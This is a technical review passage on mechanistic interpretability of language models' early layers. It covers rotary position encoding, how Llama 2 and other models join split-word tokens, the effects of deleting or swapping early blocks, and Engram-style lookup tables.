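Golimblevskaia and colleagues had a language model grade the descriptions of Gemma's features. They were generally clearer than descriptions based on the texts that activate a feature most, and better at predicting what would activate it. But they were also more likely to leave out some of what the feature responds to. A feature that responds to "bank" on its own may have a second role that appears only in context, which testing single tokens cannot reveal.

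The share of confirmed features was high in the early layers of all three models. In Gemma and Llama it dropped in the middle layers and partly recovered later, while GPT-2 had no such drop. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suspect that the drop comes from how Gemma and Llama represent position. The models also differ in size, training data and transcoders, so the comparison can't confirm this.

### Models with rotary positions and no biases

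Gemma, Llama and many other newer models have no position embeddings. They use rotary positions, which rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. Without biases, and leaving aside the scaling from layer normalisation, the score in the first block becomes

$$s_{ij} = e_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i}W_K\,e_j,$$

where $R_{j-i}$ is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the tokens. Of GPT-2's six terms, only the comparison of tokens is left, and it now has a different table for every distance.

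When queries and keys are rotated according to their position, the effects of position and content on the attention score no longer separate. Suppose a query and a key are both (1, 0) before the rotation. If the angle between them grows by 1 radian per token, the score is 1 at distance zero, 0.54 at distance one and −0.42 at distance two. If it grows by 0.01 radians, the score is still 0.88 at distance 50. Each head has pairs of coordinates that rotate quickly and pairs that rotate slowly, so it can use the fast ones to find a neighbour and the slow ones to gather context. But how much each pair contributes depends on the tokens, so how the score falls off with distance does too. *Positional Kernels of Attention Heads* suggests defining a kernel for each combination of query and key, which is manageable if the kernels turn out to be similar.

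The first perceptron can be easier to interpret in a model with rotary positions. The Pythia models use these and also run each block's attention step and perceptron in parallel, so the first perceptron's only input is the token's embedding. One could run it once for every token in the vocabulary and get a complete table of its outputs, so it is literally an extension of the embedding.

A table of the perceptron's outputs does not explain what it does to each token, which may be complicated. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) replaced one perceptron at a time with the linear function that fitted it best. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing the first perceptron raised the model's perplexity by 513%, while replacing the one in the eleventh block raised it by 1.9%, the smallest increase for any block. In GPT-2 Large, no replacement raised perplexity by more than 3.7%, even in the first block.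 A linear function can therefore nearly replace the first perceptron of GPT-2 Large, but the first perceptron of Pythia-2.8B must add something to the tokens that no linear function of their embeddings can supply.

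## How Llama 2 joins the pieces of a split word

Language models process text as tokens, but the meaning of a sentence depends mostly on whole words. Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, splits "northeastern" into " n", "ort", "he" and "astern". *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) points out that none of these tokens means "north" or "east". "Hawaii" becomes two tokens, and "hawaii" becomes four. The model has to combine such pieces into a representation it can use as one word. GPT-2's word-joining heads show that early layers attend to the right neighbouring tokens, but this alone doesn't show that they represent the whole word.

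Most of the evidence below comes from the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, which has 32 blocks and a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens.

### Units for compound words

Researchers at Anthropic named this process detokenization in 2022. According to Kamoda and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers had found early units that respond to split words such as "Libertarian", which enters as "Libert" and "arian". These units were in models with a modified activation function meant to make units easier to interpret. The researchers had made almost no progress with the early perceptrons in ordinary models.

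Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, found such units in ordinary models, the Pythia family. They chose 21 compounds, such as "social security" and "prime factors", that mean something different from their two words separately. They trained probes that could use only a few units to distinguish each compound from other word pairs containing one of its words. For every compound, they found many individual units that did this almost perfectly.

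On a wider range of text, however, the same units also responded to unrelated phrases. One unit in the second block of the smallest Pythia model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Gurnee and colleagues found that adding the outputs of several units solves this problem. Suppose three units each output 2 for "social security" and 3 for an unrelated phrase, which is different for each unit. Each unit alone responds more strongly to its unrelated phrase, but the sum is 6 for "social security" and only 3 for each of the other phrases. With three real units, the sum separated "social security" from nearly everything else in the text.

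This is superposition, and it suits word pairs well because only one pair of tokens can end at any given position. A layer can therefore store a very large number of pairs with little risk of confusing them. As with any probe, the result doesn't show that later layers use the information.

### Forgetting the pieces

If Llama 2 replaces the pieces of a split word with a representation of the whole word, information about the pieces might fade. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of the model to predict the current token and its neighbours from a single vector. The probes' accuracy for the current and previous tokens fell sharply in the early layers at the last token of a split word or a name, but not at other tokens.

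They turned this into a score for any sequence of tokens. It adds up how much the probability of each correct token drops between Layer 1 and Layer 9, subtracts the drops for tokens outside the sequence, and divides by $1 + 2n$ for a sequence of $n$ tokens. Take a two-token word whose last position loses 0.8 for itself and 0.9 for the first piece, while the three terms for outside tokens are 0.1 each. Its score is

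$$\frac{0.8 + 0.9 - 0.3}{5} = 0.28.$$

In a passage about Thelonious Monk, "dramatic" scored 0.58 and "together," scored 0.03. The score is a poor way to list the model's vocabulary. When it was used on Wikipedia text with Llama 2, 44.9% of the sequences found were split words or names, and nearly all the split words in the text were missed. With Llama 3, whose token vocabulary is four times as large, only 5% were words or names, although some of the rest were set phrases such as "gold medalists".

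"Forgetting" may also be the wrong word, because a linear probe fails when information moves to a different direction, even if it is still in the vector.

### An inner vocabulary

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) show that the pieces of a split word can be recovered from the vector at its last token. They put this vector into a new prompt as if it were the embedding of a single token and asked Llama 2 to repeat it. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word, piece by piece, in up to 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input during training. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked.

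The researchers conclude that the model has an inner vocabulary larger than its tokenizer's. To test whether it distinguishes words from sequences of common pieces, they shuffled the pieces of real words to make nonwords, keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier that compared vectors at the last token distinguished words from nonwords with 89% accuracy in the middle layers. At the second-to-last token it reached only 61%, so the difference appears mainly once the word is complete.

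Kaplan and colleagues also split words that normally have their own token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At layer 15, the embedding closest to the last piece's vector was the original word's in more than 80% of cases. When they introduced a typing error instead of splitting the word cleanly, this happened in about 40% of cases.

In the first two or three layers of Llama 2, the last piece of a word attended strongly to the earlier pieces, and it attended to them much less in later layers. The perceptrons' outputs began to resemble the whole word a few layers before the residual stream did. Removing the roughly 5% of perceptron outputs that resembled the word cut the rate of recovery from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number at random had little effect.

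That test is partly circular, because Kaplan and colleagues used the same measure of resemblance to select the outputs and to judge the result. They avoided this problem in a second test by asking the model for the capitals of countries whose names had been split. The model answered correctly 88% of the time. This fell to 74% when they removed outputs at random and to 41% when they removed the outputs that resembled the country's name. The model therefore relies on something that the perceptrons add to the word.

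### Good and bad splits of the same word

These experiments don't show which layer joins the pieces or what attention and the perceptron each contribute. In 2026, two researchers designed an experiment to separate the two contributions. They artificially split nearly 9,000 English words that Llama 2 encodes as single tokens, so each word's ordinary token provides a reference for what the model should arrive at when it joins the pieces.

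They call their measure canonicity. It is the cosine similarity between two vectors at the end of the word, one from the split version and one from the single token:

$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\big(h^{(30)}_{\text{split}},\; h^{(30)}_{\text{whole}}\big).$$

Both vectors come from Layer 30, the second-to-last block, where similarity best predicted whether the model would continue the text in the same way. Different splits of one word can have very different results:

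| Input | Canonicity | Likeliest next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| " shown" | – | in, on, below |
| " sh" + "own" | 0.96 | in, on, below |
| " show" + "n" | 0.29 | ights, roll, eth |
| " median" | – | household, income, sal |
| " med" + "ian" | 0.92 | et, income, of |
| " media" + "n" | 0.26 | ation, in, ama |

When "shown" is split into " show" and "n", the model seems to treat the "n" as the start of a new word, such as "nights", even though "shown" is formed by adding "n" to "show".

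Artificial splits seem to be a fair test, even though models almost never see them in training. Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025) found in *Broken Tokens?* that instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4% of their performance on 20 benchmarks when the text was split at random, so whatever process joins ordinary pieces evidently handles many unusual ones too.

### Why the pairs separate attention from the perceptron

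The researchers paired each split that works with one that fails, choosing pairs that share a piece. The shared piece is the last one in one set of pairs and the first one in the other. For example, " po" + "or" works and " err" + "or" fails. Each set has more than 6,000 pairs.

To see why this helps, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the vectors at the two pieces when they enter a block. The attention step adds $a(x_1, x_2)$ to the second vector, and the perceptron then works on the sum:

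$$u = x_2 + a(x_1, x_2), \qquad x_2' = u + \mathrm{MLP}(u).$$

(Normalisation is left out.) When the last piece is shared, the two runs start with the same embedding at the second position, so any difference between "poor" and "error" there must come from the first position through attention. When the first piece is shared, $x_1$ is identical in both runs at every layer, because a token cannot attend to later ones. Attention then moves almost the same information in both runs, and the difference comes from the last piece itself.

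The researchers used activation patching to copy one component's output from the successful run into the failed one. They measured how much closer this brought the failed run to the successful word. When they copied the Layer 1 attention output of " po" + "or" and its like into their failed partners, the average similarity rose from 0.44 to 0.69. The successful splits themselves scored 0.91, so the patch closed

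$$\frac{0.69 - 0.44}{0.91 - 0.44} = 53\%$$

of the gap. When the pairs shared their first piece, the same patch closed only 1%, and copying the output of the Layer 1 perceptron closed 52%.

The patches also changed the model's predictions. The table shows how often its most likely next token matched the one it would predict after the whole word.

| Run | Attention patch, last piece shared | Perceptron patch, first piece shared |
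|---|---|---|
| Failed split | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Failed split, patched from an unrelated word | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Failed split, patched from its partner | 27.6% | 26.8% |
| Successful split | 60.4% | 64.0% |

Three of Layer 1's 32 heads, numbers 24, 27 and 28, carry most of the attention signal, and head 27 alone closes 17% of the gap. Head 27's output depends almost entirely on the first piece of the word. Its outputs in the two runs have a cosine similarity of 0.998 when the words share their first piece, but only 0.144 when they don't.

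The perceptron result is a little harder to interpret. The perceptron's output differs between the two runs because the last pieces differ, so copying it could give later layers only the identity of the last piece, much as GPT-2's first perceptron gives each token a second embedding. Patching from an unrelated word doesn't rule this out, since that word ends in another piece. A stricter control would patch from a word with the right last piece and the wrong first one.

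Early heads also attend to the previous token in ordinary text, so the researchers repeated the attention patch on 1,000 two-word sequences, using pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". The patch closed 6.2% of the gap between the paired sequences, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure, so the signal is much more important inside a word than between words. But phrases like "the cat" are easy to distinguish from split words. Testing compounds like "social security", which fall between the two, would show whether the heads respond to word boundaries or to any two tokens that belong together.

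All this happens earlier than the recovery that Kaplan and colleagues observed, which peaked at Layer 15 for artificially split words. The two results are compatible because after Layer 2 the vector at the last piece contains enough information for later layers to arrive at the right word, but it takes several more layers to resemble the word's own embedding.

### Lookup or composition

Kaplan and colleagues describe the perceptrons as retrieving the word from memory after attention gathers its pieces. The paired-split experiment tested a strict version of this idea, in which the perceptron works like a lookup table, by scaling the signal from attention. A lookup table should return the stored word when the signal is strong enough to match an entry, and nothing when it is weaker. If the perceptron instead blends the signal with the last piece's embedding, its output should change gradually.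 The result counted against a lookup table, and the researchers describe the perceptron as a continuous transformation of its two inputs.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft", meaning that several stored vectors combine to form a word and that a word can be stored in more than one layer. A perceptron with thousands of smooth units could hold such a memory and still respond gradually to a stronger signal. Llama 2 also seems to need some kind of memory. In an example from Feucht and colleagues, "patrolling" is split into "pat" and "rolling". No general rule for combining the meanings of those two pieces would produce the meaning of "patrolling", so the weights must contain something specific to that combination.

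How much of the joining is specific to each word may depend on the model. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, tested a simple rule of adding the vectors of the two pieces. They used 3,432 English words that exist as single tokens and can also be split in two. For each model, they fitted one rotation from the sums to the whole-word vectors, then checked on held-out words whether the vector nearest to the rotated sum was that of the correct word.

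In Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, addition worked well at every depth. In Qwen2.5 and Falcon, it worked in the early layers but less well in later ones. In Llama 3 and 3.1, it worked moderately at the embedding and hardly at all in later layers, "suggesting non-linear composition or memorization". When the pieces went through the model together, so that attention could act between them, the sums matched well in Llama's middle layers too. In all the models, words with a visible structure, such as "prepared", were easier to build by addition than root words. This would be expected if the models partly compose regular words and mostly store irregular ones.

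Peng and colleagues did not include Llama 2, and they looked for resemblance without intervening in the models. Their results are still a good reason not to expect a single answer for all language models.

### Words in more than two pieces

Longer words take more layers to join, but not in proportion to their length. The researchers split words into up to six pieces, made pairs that differed only in the first piece, and copied the whole residual stream at the last position from one word to the other. This closed 80% of the gap by Layer 2 for two-piece words, Layer 5 for three-piece words, and Layer 6 for six-piece words.

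Distance matters as well as length. If three-piece words differed in the middle piece instead of the first, Layer 3 was enough.

The middle pieces pass the signal along. The researchers took a successful run and replaced the vector at a middle piece with the one from the failed partner. The middle piece is the same token in both, so the vectors differ only in what attention has brought from earlier positions. In five-piece words, each middle position mattered for two or three layers, about one layer later than the position before it. Replacing all the middle positions at once lowered canonicity by 9% in three-piece words and by 21% in five-piece words. In five-piece words, this joint effect was 1.6 times the sum of the separate effects, so when one middle piece fails to pass the signal, the others partly make up for it.

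### Twelve models and three kinds of position encoding

The researchers repeated the two-piece tests on eleven other models. In all twelve, attention first brings information from the earlier piece, and perceptrons in the same or slightly later layers combine it with the last one. (In Pythia, which runs the two in parallel, these steps need separate blocks.) The number of layers varied with how the model represents position:

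| Position encoding | Models | Gap closed after Layer 1 | Layer where 80% is closed, two pieces | Same, four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | Llama 2, Gemma 2, GPT-J, three Pythia models | 52–83% | 1–3 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM | 51% | 5 | 17 |
| Learned embeddings | GPT-2 Large and XL, GPT-Neo, two OPT models | 2–26% | 5–10 | 11–17 |

ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. Like rotary encoding, it gives heads direct access to relative position. The researchers suggest that this lets a head pick out the previous token in one step, while a model with learned position embeddings has to work out from two tokens' absolute positions that they are neighbours.

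The researchers have not tested this explanation. The models differ in many other ways, but none of the other properties the researchers compared separates them into the same groups. For example, GPT-J reaches 80% at Layer 1 and the larger OPT model reaches it at Layer 10, although the two are similar in size and use the same tokenizer. Training two models that differ only in their position encoding would show whether the explanation is correct.

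The larger GPT-2 models had closed only 2.3% of the gap by the end of the second block. If GPT-2 Small is similar, the word-joining heads in its first block begin a process that takes many more layers to finish.

### Predicting whether a split will work

If early layers do the joining, their activity should reveal whether it has succeeded. The researchers ranked split words by canonicity, took the top and bottom fifths, and computed the direction between the average vectors of the two groups:

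$$\hat d = \frac{\mu_{\text{success}} - \mu_{\text{failure}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{success}} - \mu_{\text{failure}}\rVert}.$$

Projecting a new word's vector onto $\hat d$ then gives its predicted chance of success, on an arbitrary scale. At Layer 2 of Llama 2, this prediction had an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. With shuffled labels, the AUROC was at chance. A direction computed from isolated words still reached 0.91 on different words in sentences, so it wasn't specific to the words used to compute it. Across the twelve models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

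These numbers somewhat overstate the probe's performance, because leaving out the middle 60% of words removes all the borderline cases. A tool that warned users about badly split words would have to handle those too.

### Rare words and other languages

The paired-split experiment needs a single-token version of each word for comparison, so it covers only words common enough to have one. Joining matters most for rare words, technical terms and names, which the tokenizer always splits. It is uncertain whether the model treats these words the same way, since it has never received them as single tokens.

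There is some evidence that it builds them up in a similar order. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) applied the repetition test of Kaplan and colleagues to parts of words in Qwen3, in fourteen languages. The name "Layla" is split into "L", "ay" and "la". The model could repeat "Lay" from the vector at "ay" in the first layer, and the full name from the vector at "la" in the fifth. These intermediate steps are consistent with the relays in artificially split words, although being able to read out "Lay" doesn't prove that the model needs it to form "Layla".

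At the other extreme, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, fed three newer models English questions one character at a time. They measured what share of the normal tokens appeared among the five nearest embeddings at any position. On one set of school science questions, the share peaked at 97% in Gemma 2, 54% in Qwen2.5 and 70% in Llama 3.2. Removing the recovered tokens' directions from the early layers made the answers much worse, as did blocking attention between characters of the same token. The models therefore need this joining to answer well, but a model that recovers more tokens doesn't always answer better. Splitting these questions into characters lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy by only 2.3 points and Llama 3.2's by 35.8, even though Llama 3.2 recovered more tokens.

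English may also be an unusually easy case. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, split text at random in 27 languages. Performance fell by an average of 23.7% in Llama 3.1, 11.4% in Qwen3 and 9.9% in Gemma 3, and it fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. They left nine other languages, including Bengali and Tamil, out of the main comparison because Qwen3's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters, which leaves hardly any other way to split them. Artificial splits are therefore least informative for languages in which a model must join many pieces to form a word.

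## What happens when early layers are removed or replaced

The experiments on GPT-2 and Llama 2 show some of what early blocks do, but not whether other blocks could do it instead. Researchers have studied this by deleting or reordering blocks, and more recently by building models that use a lookup table for part of the early computation.

### Deleting and swapping blocks

If two neighbouring blocks add $B_1$ and $B_2$ to the residual stream, together they turn a vector $x$ into

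$$x + B_1(x) + B_2\big(x + B_1(x)\big).$$

Deleting the first of two consecutive residual blocks, $B_1$ and $B_2$, leaves $x + B_2(x)$, where $x$ is the vector entering the pair. Swapping the blocks gives $x + B_2(x) + B_1(x + B_2(x))$, so both still contribute, but each receives a different input than before. If each block changes the vector only a little, a swap should do less damage than a deletion.

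Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) tried both in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, on 16 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion weights from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They changed one place in a model at a time, ran the model on a million tokens without retraining it, and compared its most likely next token with the original model's.

The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy when a block was deleted or swapped, though this range evidently excludes the first block. Deleting or swapping that block was "catastrophic" in every model, whatever its size or family. The damaged models spread their probability over a great many tokens rather than getting stuck on one. Most predictions survived changes to the middle blocks, where swaps did less harm than deletions. Accuracy fell again when the changes were to the final blocks. In some models, swapping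 the last two blocks was about as harmful as disturbing the first, while the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

### Why a large loss is hard to interpret

During training, every later block adapts to the first block's output. If the first block is removed, the later blocks receive vectors unlike any they were trained on, and they may fail regardless of what the first block computed. Lad and colleagues themselves write that the rest of the network is "thrown off distribution".

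*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* gives an example from Neel Nanda in which a component adds 100 to the residual stream whatever the input is. The later layers come to rely on this constant, so setting the component's output to zero ruins the model, even though the component carried no information about the text. Swapping the first two blocks has the same weakness, because the second block then receives raw embeddings instead of the first block's output.

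There are several controls, and each of them answers part of the objection.

**Mean ablation** replaces a component's output with its average over many inputs. This keeps the constant part of the output and removes only the part that depends on the input. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) did this to the first-layer attention heads of a small transformer, and the mean squared error rose only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. However, the perceptron stayed in place, and the task was a simple numerical one. Lad and colleagues chose zero ablation to make their deletions comparable with their swaps.

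**Resample ablation** is activation patching with activations from a run on another input, so later layers still receive realistic vectors. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) replaced the input of each layer at one token position at a time and found the largest effect at layers 0 and 39. But the input to layer 0 is the token's embedding, so replacing it amounts to changing the word. The study also found that layer 0 usually did not need to mix information between tokens.

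Zyphra, an AI company, describes pruning experiments in which researchers removed a block of layers and then briefly fine-tuned the model to "heal" the damage. Fine-tuning can adapt the later layers to their new input. If a model recovered after losing its first block, the original drop in performance may have come largely from later layers receiving input they weren't trained on. The other blocks could also have learned to do the missing work, so the fine-tuning has to be brief.

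Gentler replacements also reduce the mismatch, and Balogh's linear substitutes for perceptrons still did great damage in the first block of Pythia-2.8B.

A small loss after removing a layer is also ambiguous. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer was removed, a later one could increase its contribution and make up for part of the loss. The robust middle blocks may therefore do more than the deletions suggest. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) tracked this kind of repair in models that make predictions from tables of data, and found that later layers generally repaired the damage from a skipped layer unless it was the first. The first layer may have a unique function, or the later layers may be unable to use the input they receive without it.

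### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues propose that language models work in four stages, which may overlap. Most of the evidence for them comes from other measurements.

| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence besides deletion and swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins nearby tokens into words and names | Early heads attend mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds features that depend on context | Probes for word meaning do best in the middle layers |
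| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate next tokens | Units that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | Removes unlikely candidates | Units that suppress particular tokens become common near the end |

The deletion results are evidence that the first block has a special role and, less consistently, that the last block does too. They can't be used to distinguish the second stage from the third, because both are in the part of the model where deletions do little harm.

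These results also don't show that the first block joins tokens. Lad and colleagues describe that block as an extension of the embedding and place the joining right after it. (They write that the block depends only on the current token, which is too strong, since GPT-2's first block averages over dozens of earlier tokens.) Their evidence for joining is the attention pattern. In Pythia 2.8B, for instance, they found an early head that attends from the last piece of a four-token word back to the earlier pieces, most strongly to the first.

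For the second stage, they trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers and peaked near the middle, but it stayed below roughly 65%, where guessing gives 50%. The logit lens showed that the models' predictions were still very uncertain at that depth.

The evidence for the last two stages comes from later layers. To find units that promote or suppress tokens, the researchers multiplied each unit's output weights by the unembedding matrix and looked for units with a strong effect on a few tokens. Promoting units were most common about 85% of the way through the network, and suppressing units outnumbered them in the final layers. Running a group of late blocks twice also made the predictions more certain, as expected if those blocks sharpen them.

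### Cutting the context short

If early layers mainly process nearby tokens, removing distant text should hardly change their output. Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind tested this without altering the model. They took passages from a large text collection, recorded the residual stream at a token, and ran the model again on only the last 1, 5 or 10 tokens, ending with that one.

They compared the two vectors at each layer by cosine similarity, after subtracting the average vector over all tokens. This step matters because residual vectors share a large component. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98. If the average is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites.

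With five tokens of context, the similarity was much higher in the early layers than in later ones. It declined gradually until about layer 10 and then levelled off. Keeping only the current token gave a much lower similarity than keeping five, even after the first block, so the early layers use neighbouring tokens as well as the current one.

The researchers concluded that early layers only "somewhat" specialise in local processing, because the similarity usually stayed below 1 even with ten tokens. They suggest squaring the similarity to estimate roughly how much information the vectors share, so a similarity of 0.9 would mean that about 81% is the same and the rest depends on more distant text. This fits GPT-2's context heads, which already gather information from more distant text in the first block.

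The similarity also depended on the kind of token. After the first block, with ten tokens of context, it was extremely high for word pieces and less common words, lower for common words such as "the", and lower still for punctuation. The researchers guess that a model has to join word pieces before it can do much else with them, whereas the meaning of a comma is clear from the start. They also mention earlier findings that a comma can store a summary of the clause before it, and that clause may be longer than ten tokens.

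### Single words and context in GPT-2

A related idea is that early layers handle the meaning of single words and later layers adjust it to the context. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (Hatua, 2025) tested this for sentiment by patching activations in all 12 blocks of GPT-2 Small. A 95% accurate probe on the last layer measured how much each patch changed the sentiment.

When the two sentences differed in one sentiment word, patches in layers 0–3 had the strongest effects. The average variability of these effects between contexts was 0.038, compared with 0.356 in layers 4–11. To test the effects of context, Hatua used 8,000 sentence pairs involving negation, sarcasm, intensifiers and similar changes. Hatua expected these effects to peak in the middle layers, but none of them did. Layers 8–11 accounted for 46% of the total effect, layers 4–7 for 39% and layers 0–3 for 15%.

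The late effects agree with the general idea, but the division is less clean than these totals suggest. Several kinds of change, including double negation and the genre of a film, peaked in layers 0–2. And some of the "contextual" pairs only replace one word with its opposite, such as "incredible" with "abysmal", yet that group peaked in layer 11. (Hatua describes 14 kinds of change but counts 15 peaks, because one kind appears in both the early and the late group.)

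The patches are also weak evidence about what each block computes. Copying the residual stream at the position of "wonderful" right after the first block has almost the same effect as changing the word in the input. That effect would be large and stable even if the first block did nothing to sentiment. So the study shows where a word's sentiment can be changed more clearly than it shows which block computes it.

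### Replacing early work with a lookup table

Models trained from the start with a different design avoid the mismatch that deletion causes. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), at DeepSeek and Peking University, introduced one such design, Engram, in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. They argue that ordinary models waste their early blocks on rebuilding fixed phrases. In an example they take from earlier work, a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales" represents the last token as a country in its first three layers, as a royal title in the next two, and as Diana only in the sixth.

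Engram retrieves a stored vector for such phrases instead:

1. It merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space. This shrinks the vocabulary by 23%.
2. At each position, it takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens.
3. It turns each of these sequences into eight row numbers, using eight different formulas called hash functions, and reads one row from each of eight tables.
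4. It joins the 16 rows into a single vector $e$.
5. It computes a gate between 0 and 1, which depends on how well $e$ fits the current residual vector $h$, and adds the gated result to the residual stream.

Hashing is necessary because a vocabulary of about 100,000 merged tokens allows 10 billion pairs, far too many for each to have its own row, so different pairs have to share rows. For example, in a simplified table with seven rows, where the pair of tokens $(a, b)$ gets row $5a + b$ modulo 7, the pairs (12, 30) and (3, 40) both get row 6. In a second table, with 11 rows and the formula $a + 3b$ modulo 11, they get rows 3 and 2. Two pairs that share a row in one table are very unlikely to share a row in all eight.

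The gate in the last step is

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h)\cdot\mathrm{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

where norm rescales a vector to a standard size and $d$ is the number of its entries. The module then adds $\alpha W_V e$ to $h$, along with the output of a short convolution over neighbouring positions. If the fraction in brackets is 2, the gate is 0.88 and most of the stored vector gets through. If it is −3, the gate is 0.05. The rows themselves depend only on the tokens, so the gate is what allows the model to ignore a stored phrase that doesn't suit the context.

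### Does the table relieve the early blocks?

Cheng and colleagues compared two models that each had 26.7 billion weights, the same training text and the same computation per token. One model had 5.7 billion of its weights in Engram modules, which were placed in the second and fifteenth of its 30 blocks. It scored slightly higher than the other model on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge (50.7% against 48.8%), and the difference was larger on BBH, a set of reasoning problems (55.9% against 50.9%). Engram modules are tables of phrases with no obvious way to reason, so the researchers suggest that they freed other parts of the model to do so.

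The logit lens gives more direct evidence: the Engram model's early blocks were closer to its final prediction than the ordinary model's were to its own. In a comparison of how similarly the two models' layers represent a set of inputs, the fifth layer of the Engram model was most like roughly the twelfth layer of the ordinary one. The inputs were the last tokens of names, where a phrase table should help most, so the shift may be smaller elsewhere.

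The memory's placement also affects the loss. In a smaller model with 12 blocks, the validation loss was 1.808 without a memory and 1.770 with one in the second block, though part of this gain may come from the 1.6 billion extra weights. With the memory's size fixed, the loss was higher when the memory was in the first block, and it also rose as the memory moved deeper than the second. Cheng and colleagues explain that the gate needs one round of attention to get information about the context, but that deeper in the model, ordinary blocks have already combined the tokens. Splitting the memory between the second and sixth blocks gave a loss of 1.768.

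This is good evidence that the lookup is most useful in the early layers, but only indirect evidence that the early blocks stop joining tokens, because none of these measurements covers what the attention heads in those blocks do. One could check this by searching both models for word-joining heads.

With Engram switched off, the trained model kept 29% of its performance on TriviaQA but 93% on C3, a reading test where the answer is in the text. The researchers warn that switching it off creates a mismatch with training, the same objection raised against deleting the first block. But a general breakdown should have hurt both tests. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a released model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Zeroing its tables lowered accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, from 52.4% to 15.6%, and the answers were still well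 formed but wrong. The tables evidently store many facts, so they do more than join tokens. Both experiments switched off all the tables at once, so they don't show how much the early one contributes.

### Later versions and a failed one

Two studies from the summer of 2026 support parts of the original account. In a small replication, *User as Engram* (2026) found that the prediction at layer 3 was much closer to the final one with Engram than without, by 3.66 on the distance measure that Cheng and colleagues used. *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026) gave a small model the tables of a larger one. A version that looked up only single tokens gained nothing, so the benefit must come from sequences of two or more, as one would expect if the tables take over joining tokens.

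Large models also use this design. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model of that name has 196 billion weights in its tables, covers sequences of up to four tokens and leaves out the convolution. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 51 billion weights in a single module near the start. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that larger tables kept lowering the loss, but benchmark accuracy levelled off. Other designs put the lookup elsewhere. *FactorEngram* (2026) mentions LongCat-Flash-Lite, which adds the stored vectors to the input embeddings, and STEM, which replaces part of the perceptron with a lookup for single tokens.

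Chen and colleagues measured the gates in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. For the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", one gate in the second block was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three pieces of "Pianoplayers". Across 4,000 questions, 32% of the two-token lookups in that block were for very common word pairs, but these made up only 3.8% of the total when each lookup was weighted by its gate and the size of its vector. The model therefore relies on the table mostly for rare names, which an ordinary model would have to assemble from their pieces.

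Not every model makes use of such a table. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes two models whose gates closed during training. Deleting the table of the larger one, with 1.77 billion weights, changed the loss by less than 0.001. Most layers in these models are recurrent and contain a short convolution over four tokens, which can combine neighbouring tokens by itself, so the table may have added little. But three quarters of the layers in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also contain short convolutions, and its table was still useful. Vollmer also discovered that, because of a software error, the attention layers had been trained with the wrong optimizer throughout, and treats every conclusion about the architecture as conditional on that.
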